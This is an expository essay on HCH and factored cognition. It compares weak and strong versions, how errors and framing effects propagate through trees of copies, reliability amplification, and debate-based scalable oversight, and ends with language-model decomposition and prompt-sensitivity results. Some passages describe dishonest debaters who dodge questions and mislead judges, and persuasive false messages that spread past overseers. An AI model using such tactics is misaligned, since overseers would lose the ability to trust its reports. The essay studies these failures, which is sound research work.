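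Strong HCH also has more than one version. In Zhu's description, copies talk to each other directly and share an external memory that they can read and change. Ought avoids shared memory because it wants each copy to follow a simple rule: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." A copy that can edit a page that other copies elsewhere in the tree rely on would need other rules as well. The answer could also depend on whether one copy corrects the complication rate before or after another copy reads it, so the definition would have to include a schedule of reads and edits. Ought's version needs no schedule because no copy can change what a pointer stands for.

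Because of these differences, people can seem to disagree about HCH when they have only misunderstood each other. For example, Zhu considers how people who don't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. He thinks this sounds difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, so two people with different versions in mind could give opposite answers and both be right.

### One ambiguous question in both versions

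In the earlier invented figures for laser eye surgery, 80 of 1,000 patients have dry eyes or see glare at night. Suppose five of these 80 have permanent damage to their sight. Hugh asks, "What share of patients does the surgery harm?"

In weak HCH, the copy has to guess whether Hugh counts dry eyes. The answer is 8% if he does and 0.5% if he doesn't, which could affect whether he has the surgery or keeps his glasses. A careful copy would report both figures if he noticed the ambiguity and had room to explain it. The copy could also reply with a question instead of an answer. Hugh would then ask a new copy a clearer question and paste in anything useful that the first one had found. With long enough messages, weak HCH can therefore imitate much of a conversation, although the new copy lacks any thoughts that the first one didn't write down.

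In strong HCH, the copy asks whether Hugh means any side effect or only permanent damage. Hugh, who hadn't thought about it, decides he means anything that would still bother him after a year. The copy, who remembers the trial, finds that 30 patients still complained after a year and reports 3%. Hugh asks how many of the 30 regret the operation, learns that only ten do, and decides to go ahead.

This conversation helped, because 3% is closer to what Hugh wants to know than either 8% or 0.5%. But the answer now depends less on the wording of Hugh's question and more on the wording of the copy's question. Hugh settled on his definition of harm only when the copy gave him two options and he liked neither. If the copy had instead asked, "Do you count dry eyes?", Hugh might have said yes, read 8% and kept his glasses.

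### What clarification can repair

Survey researchers have tested how much people gain from being able to ask what a question means. In the strictest kind of survey, interviewers read each question exactly as written, and if a respondent asks what a word means, they repeat the question or reply "whatever it means to you". *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) compared this method with four that allowed explanations. In the study, 109 people answered 12 questions about fictional characters. The questions came from US government surveys, so the official definitions determined the correct answers. Half of the scenarios were awkward. One question asked whether Pat, who babysits for different families on different days, has more than one job, and under the official definition she has only one.

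People who had to interpret survey questions themselves often understood ordinary phrases, such as "household furniture", differently from the survey's designers. People did better when interviewers could explain a term in their own words on request, and best when interviewers also offered explanations to anyone who seemed to need one. In an earlier comparison, Schober and Conrad found that letting interviewers clarify freely made answers to awkward cases almost 60% more accurate, but the interviews took more than three times as long.

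Volunteered explanations probably helped because people don't always notice that they have misunderstood. Interviewers who could explain only when asked did so in 27% of exchanges, compared with 57% for those who could also volunteer explanations. A copy of Hugh who sees only one meaning of "harm" won't ask which one Hugh intends. Hugh may notice the mistake when he reads the reply, since he knows why he asked, but he is also the person most likely to share the copy's blind spots.

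The interviewers could explain official definitions, such as the government's rule for counting babysitters. Hugh has no official definition to settle whether dry eyes are a harm. A copy's request for clarification can make him decide, and his decision may depend on how the copy asks.

Clarification does less to reduce framing effects. A copy who reads "95% satisfied" and one who reads "5% dissatisfied" both understand the wording, so neither has a reason to ask what Hugh means, though they may give him different advice.

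### Context in place of instructions

A conversation can replace part of a manual. After Hugh and a copy have discussed side effects, the label for that copy refers to someone who knows what Hugh counts as harm. Hugh can send the label to the copies who are comparing cost and effectiveness and tell them to ask that copy about doubtful cases, so nobody has to write a general rule about side effects. This also helps with knowledge that people can't put into words, because the informed copy can judge each new case when he sees it.

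The drawback is that Alice's team can inspect a manual before anyone uses it, but not a copy whose views formed during a conversation. The team also has to tell copies how to converse. Schober and colleagues gave all their interviewers the same definitions and about an hour of group training on them. The interviewers then learned different rules about when to explain a term and whether to read out the official definition, and these rules affected how well respondents understood the questions. Similarly, a manual that tells copies to ask about every doubtful word will produce a different tree from one that tells them to ask only when they are stuck.

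### More time for each copy

Follow-up messages also give a copy more time. If he has 15 minutes for each message and receives 20 messages, he works for five hours and remembers what he learned in the first hour. Hugh might not even need to split the problem, since he could give the whole question to one copy and keep telling him to carry on. The 15-minute limit would then determine only how often the copy reports back, so a designer who wants to limit the copy's total thinking time has to limit the number of messages too.

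Zhu attributes the gain to shared memory. The copies trying to build a rocket could store what they learn there and act as workers in a larger system, "much like ants in an ant colony", though he says he is still somewhat confused about the details. An ant colony can do things that no ant understands, and Yudkowsky's concern was that well-meaning copies might likewise not understand what they were helping to do.

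The extra time could be a problem in training. Someone who supplies an example of how to answer the twentieth message must first read the previous 19. If each message and its reply take a minute to read, the reading alone takes 19 minutes, which is more than the 15 allowed.

### What can go wrong in a longer conversation

Longer conversations also leave more room for a copy to talk Hugh into something. They also weaken the protection that Christiano hoped to get from a limited set of about 10⁸ messages. A copy who remembers four ten-word messages from that set has read one of 10³² possible sequences, which is more than the 10³⁰ that Christiano thought probably unsafe. Designers could check every message and still miss an argument that misleads people only when they read all four parts in order. To keep the protection, they would have to limit the whole conversation to about ten words, and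 that leaves little room for follow-ups. (A persuasive error can also travel up the tree, whichever version people use.)

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI found that conversation did not reliably expose bad arguments. *Writeup* describes debates in which one person defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong one. Even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour did not reliably pick the right answer. The dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. They also often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Copies of Hugh have no motive to deceive, but a sincere copy who starts with a bad breakdown of the surgery question could mislead him in the same way.

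Some evidence about drift is reassuring, at least for factual questions. An interviewer who explains questions freely might pull respondents towards the interviewer's own interpretation, making answers to the same interviewer more alike. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) tested this in a national face-to-face survey, reported in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*. Conversational interviews improved the answers without substantially or frequently increasing this similarity. I expect more drift when the copies discuss how much a risk matters, because they have no official definition to return to.

 

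The order of messages also matters, as it did for Klein and colleagues' question about foreign reporters. In weak HCH, the order in which Hugh reads his replies can influence him, but each copy starts fresh. In strong HCH, a copy who has just spent an hour on complications may give a gloomier answer about the benefits than one who heard about the benefits first.

Pointers let Hugh check whether the order of his questions affects the advice, which ordinary conversation doesn't allow. He can ask @1 about complications and then benefits, then go back to @1 and ask in the reverse order. The copy won't remember the first attempt. If the advice is the same both times, the order of those two questions probably didn't matter. If it differs, Hugh has two answers and no rule for choosing between them. Checking every order also soon becomes impractical, since five follow-ups can come in 120 orders.

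Barnes and colleagues used the same idea to deal with ambiguity. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill over. If it includes the air, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked, and the opponent couldn't reliably explain the trick to the judge in a few hundred characters.

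The remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment he made the claim, before he knew which step the opponent would challenge. He then has to commit to one meaning, or several such copies will contradict each other. Barnes and colleagues found this promising in several practical examples. Hugh could also do this by asking @2, rather than @5, what "harm" meant. @5 has since built an argument on the word and may sincerely misremember its meaning in a way that supports that argument.

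### When the copies are real people

Nobody can save a person's state of mind and resume it later, so experiments with people need a substitute. As with the timer, Ought would bring in a new worker for each message to the same pointer, and that worker would see only the written workspace. Such an experiment is close to weak HCH with a transcript attached to each question. It can show whether written context helps, but it can't measure how much a copy would gain from remembering his own thoughts, or how much those thoughts would bias him.

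Barnes and colleagues describe two substitutes for questioning an earlier copy. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the point in question. The opponent confirms what he meant, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever.

The other substitute, which they had not tested, uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room before the debate starts. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed claim and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. But Bob's partner is a different person, so the two answers may differ even if Bob has been consistent, a problem that copies of Hugh wouldn't have.

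### What the complexity results prove

Hubinger has proved some results about how much weak and strong HCH can compute. He assumes that the human can solve any problem in the class P and nothing harder, which means that the time the human needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. He also assumes that the model has reached the fixed point exactly, and that the human makes no mistakes in following a procedure designed for the problem.

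He first proved that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows as a power of the question's length. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* extends this to EXP, where the computer's running time can grow exponentially with such a power. In the proof, the copies simulate a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. To find the machine's state after step i, a copy asks three questions about step i − 1: one about the machine's state and the symbol it was reading, and two about the symbols on either side. The copy then looks up the machine's rule for that situation and returns the new state and symbol. A copy asked about step 0 gives the starting state. Each question is about an earlier step, so the chain of questions always ends. The questions also stay short, because even the number of the billionth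 step has only ten digits.

For strong HCH, Hubinger's result is R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some program is guaranteed to settle eventually. Here the copies pass the tape along using pointers, and each opens only the part he needs, so the tape can be any length. The proof uses pointers to text but no follow-up messages, so it provides no evidence that conversation helps. These results are all lower bounds, so they don't establish that weak HCH can do no more than EXP.

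A real Hugh doesn't meet the assumptions. Sorting a list is in P, for example, but he can't sort a trillion names in 15 minutes. The results still show that the structure of the tree need not limit it to problems one person could solve.

The theorems don't show how sensitive HCH is to wording, because their proofs fix the wording of each subquestion. In the EXP proof for weak HCH, each subquestion consists of the problem and one or two numbers in a fixed format. In the proof for strong HCH, it consists of the problem, the machine's state, the current symbol and pointers to the tape on either side. In both proofs, anyone who follows the procedure will give the same answer, whatever their values or habits. The theorems require only that some such procedure exists, and don't restrict what the human does with other questions.

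Hubinger's results hold in both versions of HCH for a Hugh who follows the procedure perfectly whenever a question arrives in the right format, but answers every other question by counting its letters. He says yes if the number is even and no if it is odd. He would therefore say no to "Should I get laser eye surgery?", which has 25 letters, and yes to "Should I have laser eye surgery?", which has 26.

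## How differences spread through a tree of copies

When a designer adds a sentence to the manual or shortens the time limit by five minutes, the change applies to Hugh and every copy of him in the tree. Each copy may answer a little differently, and the replies he reads from other copies may also differ a little. How much Hugh's final answer changes depends on how these differences combine as answers are passed up the tree.

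### A ceiling on the difference

Suppose first that only one person's settings change, while his oracle stays the same. Let e be the largest shift this can cause in his answers, over all questions and oracles. We measure shifts as in the coupling argument, so if e is 0.01, the old and new answers can match at least 99% of the time.

Now change the settings for everyone. Number the levels of the tree from 0 at the bottom, where nobody consults anyone, to d at the top, where Hugh sits. Let s₀, s₁ and so on be the largest shifts in the answers at each level. At the bottom, s₀ is at most e. Higher up, both the copy and the replies he reads have changed, and we can make these changes one at a time. If the old copy gets the new replies, the coupling inequality limits the shift in his answer to c times the shift one level down, where c is the most consultations anyone makes on average. Replacing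 the old copy with the new one then adds at most e. So

sₖ ≤ e + c × sₖ₋₁,

and working up from the bottom gives

shift at the top ≤ e(1 + c + c² + … + cᵈ).

The sum in brackets is also the largest average number of people the tree can contain, so the bound allows a shift of e for each person. For the ten people in the surgery tree, the bound is 10e. With c = 3 and d = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121. If e is 0.001, the answer at the top can shift by at most 0.121. If e is 0.01, the bound is 1.21, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. Klein and colleagues found a much larger framing effect for the disease problem, a shift of nearly 30 percentage points. With e that large, the bound exceeds 1 for a tree of four people.

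This is an upper bound because it treats every copy's question as the most sensitive one, although most copies in the surgery tree only look things up. It also assumes that any changed reply changes the answer above it, and that changes never cancel out.

Some trees do come close to the ceiling. *Odds Law* (2026) analyses trees in which an answer is right only if everyone who contributed to it did their part correctly, and people's errors are independent. Suppose a change of settings makes each of the 121 people slip one time in 1,000. The chance that nobody slips is 0.999¹²¹, or 88.6%, so Hugh's answer is wrong 11.4% of the time. But if everyone above the bottom puts the same question to three copies and follows the majority, two of the three must give wrong answers to mislead the person asking. Hugh's error rate then stays at about 0.1%, although c, d and e are the same in both trees.

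### How the replies are combined

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure of this difference. A way of combining answers is ρ-stable if, when each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 99 published papers, where a claim counts as true if most of the papers are correct and support it. If 66 papers support it, 17 of them, about a quarter, have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one of them being wrong changes the result, so ρ is 50. If the rule instead requires all 99 papers to support the claim, and they all do, ρ is 99.

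For someone who consults 99 copies, the coupling inequality would allow errors to grow up to 99-fold at each level. If the person follows the majority and two-thirds of the copies agree, errors can grow only about fourfold. But stability depends on how close the vote is as well as on the rule. If Hugh's reasons for and against surgery are nearly balanced, one changed reply can change the outcome even under majority voting.

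Li and colleagues build this into the rules of a debate. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and she loses at once if Bob shows that her breakdown is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each matters, and they repeat the process on it. If Alice's original claim is false, she loses each run with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. For ρ = 4 and four rounds, that is one in 256. Checking every branch of a four-level tree with 99 subclaims at each step would mean reading about 96 million answers.

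HCH has no such rule, but a manual could tell copies to avoid conclusions that one reply would overturn. Copies would then also avoid some correct conclusions, because some correct arguments are fragile. A mathematical proof, for example, fails if one step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for claims of that kind, but that wouldn't help with a close decision about surgery.

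### Checks and reliability amplification

Copies can also catch errors before they reach Hugh. If one copy reports that surgery costs less than ten years of glasses, another can add up Hugh's old receipts, and a mistake in either calculation will probably show. Ought describes a version of the tree in which workers keep improving earlier answers. When an answer changes, the system marks the question above it as stale so that someone will revisit it.

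Another check is to ask the same question several times. If three copies each have an independent 10% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Christiano proposed a more general method, reliability amplification, in October 2016. Three agents talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each agent has a small chance ε of going bad, the chance that at least two do is about 3ε², which Christiano considers small enough to ignore. The harder case is when one agent goes bad, which has a chance of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, bringing the failure rate back to ε. So the method helps only if the two good agents can recognise good proposals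 better than chance.

Computers gain reliability by doing a calculation three times and taking the majority result, but Christiano explains why this is harder with open-ended questions. Suppose an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the good copies can't agree on an answer, nothing singles out the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1%. The agents also need roughly equal abilities, since a much cleverer bad agent could outargue the others. Copies of Hugh meet this condition, but the time they spend on discussion leaves them less time to think.

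Checking can keep up with a growing tree only if the initial error rate is low enough. Suppose that adding a level multiplies the error rate by ten, and a vote among three copies then reduces it. If the error rate starts at 0.1%, it rises to 1% and the vote cuts it to 0.03%, so the larger tree is more reliable. An initial rate of 1% rises to 10% and falls only to 2.8%, and the next level makes it worse again. The break-even point is about one error in 300. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that the gains would outweigh the losses. He wrote that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to attempts to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

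### Errors that copies share

The vote reduced errors from 10% to 2.8% only because the copies erred independently. Copies given the same wording and manual share many errors. If a gap in the manual misleads every copy on the same 10% of questions, the majority is wrong on those questions however many copies Hugh asks.

Most real cases will involve both shared and independent errors. Suppose all copies go wrong together on 8% of questions, and independent slips account for the other two points of a 10% error rate. A majority vote among three copies lowers the error rate to about 8.1%, and adding voters can't lower it below 8%. Voting can even increase the error rate. If errors always come in pairs, and each of the three possible pairs is wrong together on 5% of questions, each copy is wrong on 10% of questions but the majority is wrong on 15%.

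A reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that the proposal assumes a small chance of failure on every question. On questions where the agent usually fails, the scheme makes failure more likely. For example, if each copy independently has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three copies is wrong about 65% of the time.

Voting can also increase the effect of a setting. Tversky and Kahneman found that 72% of people chose the certain programme in the disease problem when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 22% when they were described as deaths. Suppose Hugh would choose it with the same probabilities on any one occasion. If three copies vote independently and the majority decides, the figures become 81% and 12%. The gap between the wordings grows from 50 points to almost 70, because voting reduces the random variation in Hugh's choices.

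To reduce shared errors, Hugh needs copies who are given different inputs. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study ways to verify a computation that relies on human answers. One of their methods requires that the output stay the same if a small fraction of those answers are wrong. They consider this requirement natural because people make mistakes, and an output that a few mistakes could change wouldn't mean much. To meet it, they suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

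Rephrasing a question can help with errors that come from its wording, as it did earlier, but not when Hugh lacks knowledge that other people might have. Debate experiments have usually had one judge per question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) introduces several ways of using more, citing evidence that groups can judge more accurately than individuals. But if the tree contains a hundred different people, it no longer defines what Hugh would think. Designers who want Hugh's values but fewer of his mistakes would need another setting that determines which questions go to Hugh and which go to others.

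Shared errors can also make Hugh too confident. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical set of ten research papers, each providing evidence that an AI system is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, someone who treats them as independent will greatly underestimate the danger. Similarly, if ten copies relied on the same clinical trial, Hugh could count it ten times and turn odds of 2 to 1 in favour of surgery into 1,024 to 1. To combine the replies correctly, Hugh needs to know what each one is based on, and a short answer may not include that.

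### Persuasive answers

Some errors are more likely than others to be passed up the tree. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that HCH selects for answers that people want to pass on. He imagines a copy far down the tree who ignores his question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the argument is compelling, the copy above passes it on, whether or not it is correct. An enormous tree will produce many such messages, and the ones that reach the top may be extremely persuasive. This selection can happen even when every copy is doing his best.

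Invented figures show how strong this selection could be. In cousin_it's ten-level tree, a billion people work at the bottom, and a message takes nine steps to reach Hugh. Suppose one in 1,000 of the people at the bottom writes a message of this sort. If each person above passes it on 5% of the time, the expected number of these messages that reach Hugh is about 0.000002. If each passes it on 20% of the time, the number is about 0.5. Quadrupling the chance at each step therefore multiplies the expected number by about 260,000.

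The manual affects those rates. An instruction to pass on anything important would help news of a retracted trial reach Hugh, but it would also help false alarms reach him. A designer who tested this instruction on one copy at a time would see only a modest change in what each copy passes on.

Wei Dai, though "pretty skeptical" about HCH himself, questioned how far Wentworth could argue from the failures of real organisations. Economists usually explain those failures by conflicting interests, which copies of one person don't have. He asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough to overcome such failures. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thought the main difficulty was finding out who contributed what, which takes information as well as goodwill. He added that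 even well-meaning people tend to conceal evidence against their own answers, which helps those answers spread.

Wentworth's start-ups are some evidence that shared goals aren't enough, but they don't show how often a false message would get past nine readers who are all Hugh. Copies might be unusually good at spotting the kind of argument Hugh finds too tempting, or unusually bad at resisting it. Wentworth thought copies of him would look out for this sort of selection, though he wasn't confident. He noted that most people probably expect an organisation of copies of themselves to work better than existing ones, and that most of them are probably wrong. He would be much more optimistic if the copies could run experiments, because they could then test a persuasive claim about dry eyes on patients.

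Christiano is less worried about ordinary mistakes. In his exchange with Collman, he wrote that most errors people might make don't seem to contribute to large-scale, goal-directed behaviour in HCH. A copy who misreads a price and another who forgets a side effect are not working towards a shared goal. He was more worried that highly optimised outputs from a machine-learning system could lead people to behave harmfully. The two views are compatible if most errors are harmless and a few spread easily. Even a rate of one in a million would mean a thousand such messages among a billion people, so we can learn little about the worst errors from the average one.

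### What recent work assumes about judges

Researchers in scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check, have recently paid more attention to errors that people share. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the aim as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. Bowkis and colleagues, who work there, argue that current schemes, including iterated amplification, depend on a single person being able to judge each easier problem clearly and correctly, though experts may disagree about some of them. They also argue that these schemes have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

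Other schemes make related assumptions. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that debate works only if true arguments tend to persuade the judge better than false ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that when two AI consultants agree on an answer, the judge nearly always adopts it. Adopting it is sensible if the consultants make different mistakes, but two copies that share a mistake will also agree on the wrong answer.

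Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest. They compare debate with an ideal process that explores every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide each branch, which is close to an HCH tree. They expect judges' random errors to cancel out over many rounds of training, so they ask only for a limit on systematic errors. The developer would need to show that people's judgments are close enough to the truth and that the simulation is close enough to the people, but Buhl and colleagues don't know how close is enough. Their argument also requires that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims leave the overall result unchanged, and their diagram has an empty box where the evidence for this should go.

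In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, tries to design a debate that tolerates some systematic errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, may overwrite the human's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives the most damaging errors Bob can choose. Unlike a majority vote, this design doesn't require errors to be independent.

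It is hard to say which questions ε is a fraction of. They could be the questions people normally get, or the ones that trained debaters end up asking. Irving warns that these could be very different, and that debaters might concentrate on strange questions that people usually get wrong. In HCH, ε would be a fraction of the subquestions the copies ask, and a new manual changes those subquestions. So even if a team found that Hugh was wrong on only 1% of subquestions under one manual, it couldn't assume the same rate under another.

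A commenter raised a problem with limiting only the fraction of answers that Bob can overwrite. Questions about laser eye surgery, to adapt the example, are surely fewer than one in 1,000 of the questions people ask. If ε is 0.1% of those questions and Bob chooses after hearing what the debate is about, he can overwrite every answer that bears on Hugh's decision, and Alice would lose even if she were right. Another question was how to measure ε when nobody has the correct answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams who have more time. This would reveal errors that expertise and time correct, but it could miss framing effects, which Tversky's public-health officials showed despite their expertise.

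Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work. Their proofs, like those of Li and colleagues, treat the human's answer at the end of a debate as correct by definition. Buhl and colleagues narrow the problem by considering only questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements. The surgery tree has to include such judgements, because one copy must weigh a risk of complications against money and time. A team could check how often the copies get the price of glasses wrong. But HCH was supposed to define the right way to weigh the risk against money and time, so the team would need some other standard before it could count any answer to that question as an error.

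## What happens when a language model takes the human's place

Researchers now run factored cognition mostly with language models. This solves a problem that Ought had with its volunteers, because two calls to the same model are copies, with the same knowledge and habits. Each call starts with no memory of earlier calls, so researchers can ask one model the same question in two wordings, whereas each person in the disease problem saw only one wording.

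The settings in HCH(h, i, t, m) become inputs to a program. The model replaces the person h, and the prompt replaces the instructions i. The time t becomes a limit on steps or on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The form of messages m determines what one call to the model may pass to another. Anyone can reword a subquestion and run the whole tree again.

Some recent systems come close to weak HCH. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a model that opens a fresh context for a subproblem, solves it there and passes back only the answer. The copy working on the subproblem sees only that context. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines such a model formally. As with HCH, a chain of calls may never end, so the definition gives no output if the top call never returns, and the experiments cap the number of iterations.

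For questions like Hugh's, somebody has to write his preferences in the prompt, because a language model, unlike a copy of Hugh, has no other source for them. This moves part of h into i.

### Early results

The research group EleutherAI tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, on nested arithmetic problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. The model got 66% of the simplest problems right when the examples in the prompt showed every intermediate step, compared with 15% when the examples showed only the final answers. On problems with three levels of nesting, it got 17% right with the steps shown and under 2% without them. Working in steps helped at every level, but one wrong step was enough to make the final answer wrong. In a branching version, the model listed the values it needed, worked them out separately and combined them. Its accuracy there fell from 22% at one level of nesting to 0.9% at three.

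Ought later tried different ways of splitting a more realistic task. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) report results on 100 questions about research papers. In the first version, a small ranking model picked the most relevant paragraph and a language model answered from it, getting 38% of the questions right. Using the language model to choose the paragraphs raised this to 55%, and adding worked examples to the answering prompt raised it to 69%. Without the worked examples, adding a step that reviewed the chosen paragraphs and dropped some of them gave 53%.

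The worked examples often helped by showing what kind of answer the researchers wanted. In a related task on medical trials, the model's output without examples was that patients' compliance was good. With examples, the output also gave their average daily intake, about 400 kcal, and only this version counted as correct. Bob would have the same difficulty if his manual didn't specify how precisely to report compliance.

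In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when copies of a model can't see the original question. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions, a model from the Claude 1.3 generation got 86.0% right with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It got 85.6% when it wrote subquestions and answered them all in one context, and 81.8% when it answered each subquestion in a separate context, as in HCH.

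Along with that four-point loss, the written reasoning became a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer. One test added a misleading cue to the question, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. Accuracy then fell by 11.3 points with step-by-step reasoning, 16.0 with subquestions in one context, and only 3.6 with separate contexts. Splitting the question within one context gave no protection, so the protection came from keeping the copies apart. A copy that sees only its subquestion can't follow the cue unless the subquestion repeats it. The lack of context that makes Hugh's subquestions ambiguous may therefore also protect his copies from a slanted top question.

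Separate contexts also made the model rely more on its subanswers. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes into the written reasoning, the final answer changed about 34% of the time with separate contexts, compared with 10% for step-by-step reasoning. This reliance helps anyone checking the work, but it also makes a wrong subanswer more likely to lead to a wrong final answer.

### Rewording questions that have a right answer

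Prompts used to make a large difference. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model.

On some tests, the wording of the prompt now makes almost no difference to a model's accuracy. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave questions from the American law school admission test to eight reasoning models, which think at length in writing before they answer. One prompt just asked for the answer, another told the model it was an expert and prescribed a method, and the third required a single-letter answer. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% with the three prompts, and Claude Opus 4's scores varied just as little. Shuffling the answer choices made no significant difference to any model's accuracy.

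Much of this stability follows from the high scores. If GPT-5 is right on 98.8% of questions with one prompt and 98.6% with another, it must give the same answer to at least 97.4% of them. Weaker models can change more of their answers and still keep the same average. When Ku shuffled the choices, two small models that scored about 60% switched between right and wrong on 25–30% of the questions, but their averages barely changed because the switches went both ways in nearly equal numbers.

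Changing the text of the question does more harm than changing the instructions around it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. For each type of change, it reports the largest drop in score, averaged over the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped only 0.4 points with paraphrasing, but 6.5 with typos, odd spacing and similar changes. GPT-5 dropped 5.7 and 9.3 points respectively. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B did not drop with paraphrasing, but it dropped 21.6 points when padding such as quotation marks and blank lines was added around the prompt.

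These figures probably overstate the effect, because they record the worst variant of each type and Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the drops are chance. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may be part of why it looks less stable than in Ku's study. With step-by-step reasoning, however, Claude Opus 4.5 still lost an average of 2.4 points to the most damaging word-level changes, compared with 2.8 without it.

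Irrelevant material is a bigger problem. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding a red herring to questions from a graduate economics exam lowered 38 models' scores by about 11 to 14 points. Models that reason by default scored higher overall, but their scores fell about as much as the others'. In a tree, a copy might add background to a subquestion to make it clearer and get a worse answer.

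### Rewording questions that have no answer key

Hugh's question about surgery is more like a moral dilemma than an exam question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to decide who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than random variation, since the models gave different verdicts on the same unedited text 4–13% of the time. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's usual phrases, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

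Instructions mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, and where in the prompt its instructions appeared. Verdicts under these structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Agreement is probably higher on typical dilemmas, because the sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including the kind most likely to flip, that nobody was to blame. Still, a team might put "explain first, then decide" in an overseer's manual without expecting it to change the verdicts.

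Newer models seem less sensitive to wording when the options are clear. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five families of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrased dilemmas. Every family gave the same verdict for both wordings in at least nine pairs, with thinking on or off, although ten pairs are too few to establish a precise rate. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 paraphrased dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object, and detected no reliable shift in the choices of four models. Two other models had checked every paraphrase and rejected any that changed the meaning, so the result covers only careful rewording. Individual choices could also have flipped in opposite directions without changing the overall rate.

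Rewording an open-ended request can still change the response a lot, even in very recent models. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent a creature from another planet and scored its structural novelty. Across six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. Claude scored higher when asked to "Picture an organism that lives" on another planet than when asked to "Imagine a living being that evolved" there, while GPT-6 Astra scored lower. Some of this variation is noise, since there were only ten responses per wording, and "lives" doesn't mean quite the same as "evolved". But the first subquestion in the surgery tree, about which factors to consider, is also open-ended, and the rest of the tree works from the resulting list.

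### Changing the instructions in a system of many calls

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes code to inspect parts of a long text and send them to further model calls, instead of reading the text directly. A copy in strong HCH can use a pointer in much the same way. In one test, each question came with 1,000 documents, totalling 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 can read at once. The recursive system answered 91% of the questions correctly. A version that could run code but not make further calls answered 88% correctly, so most of the gain on this test came from being able to search the text.

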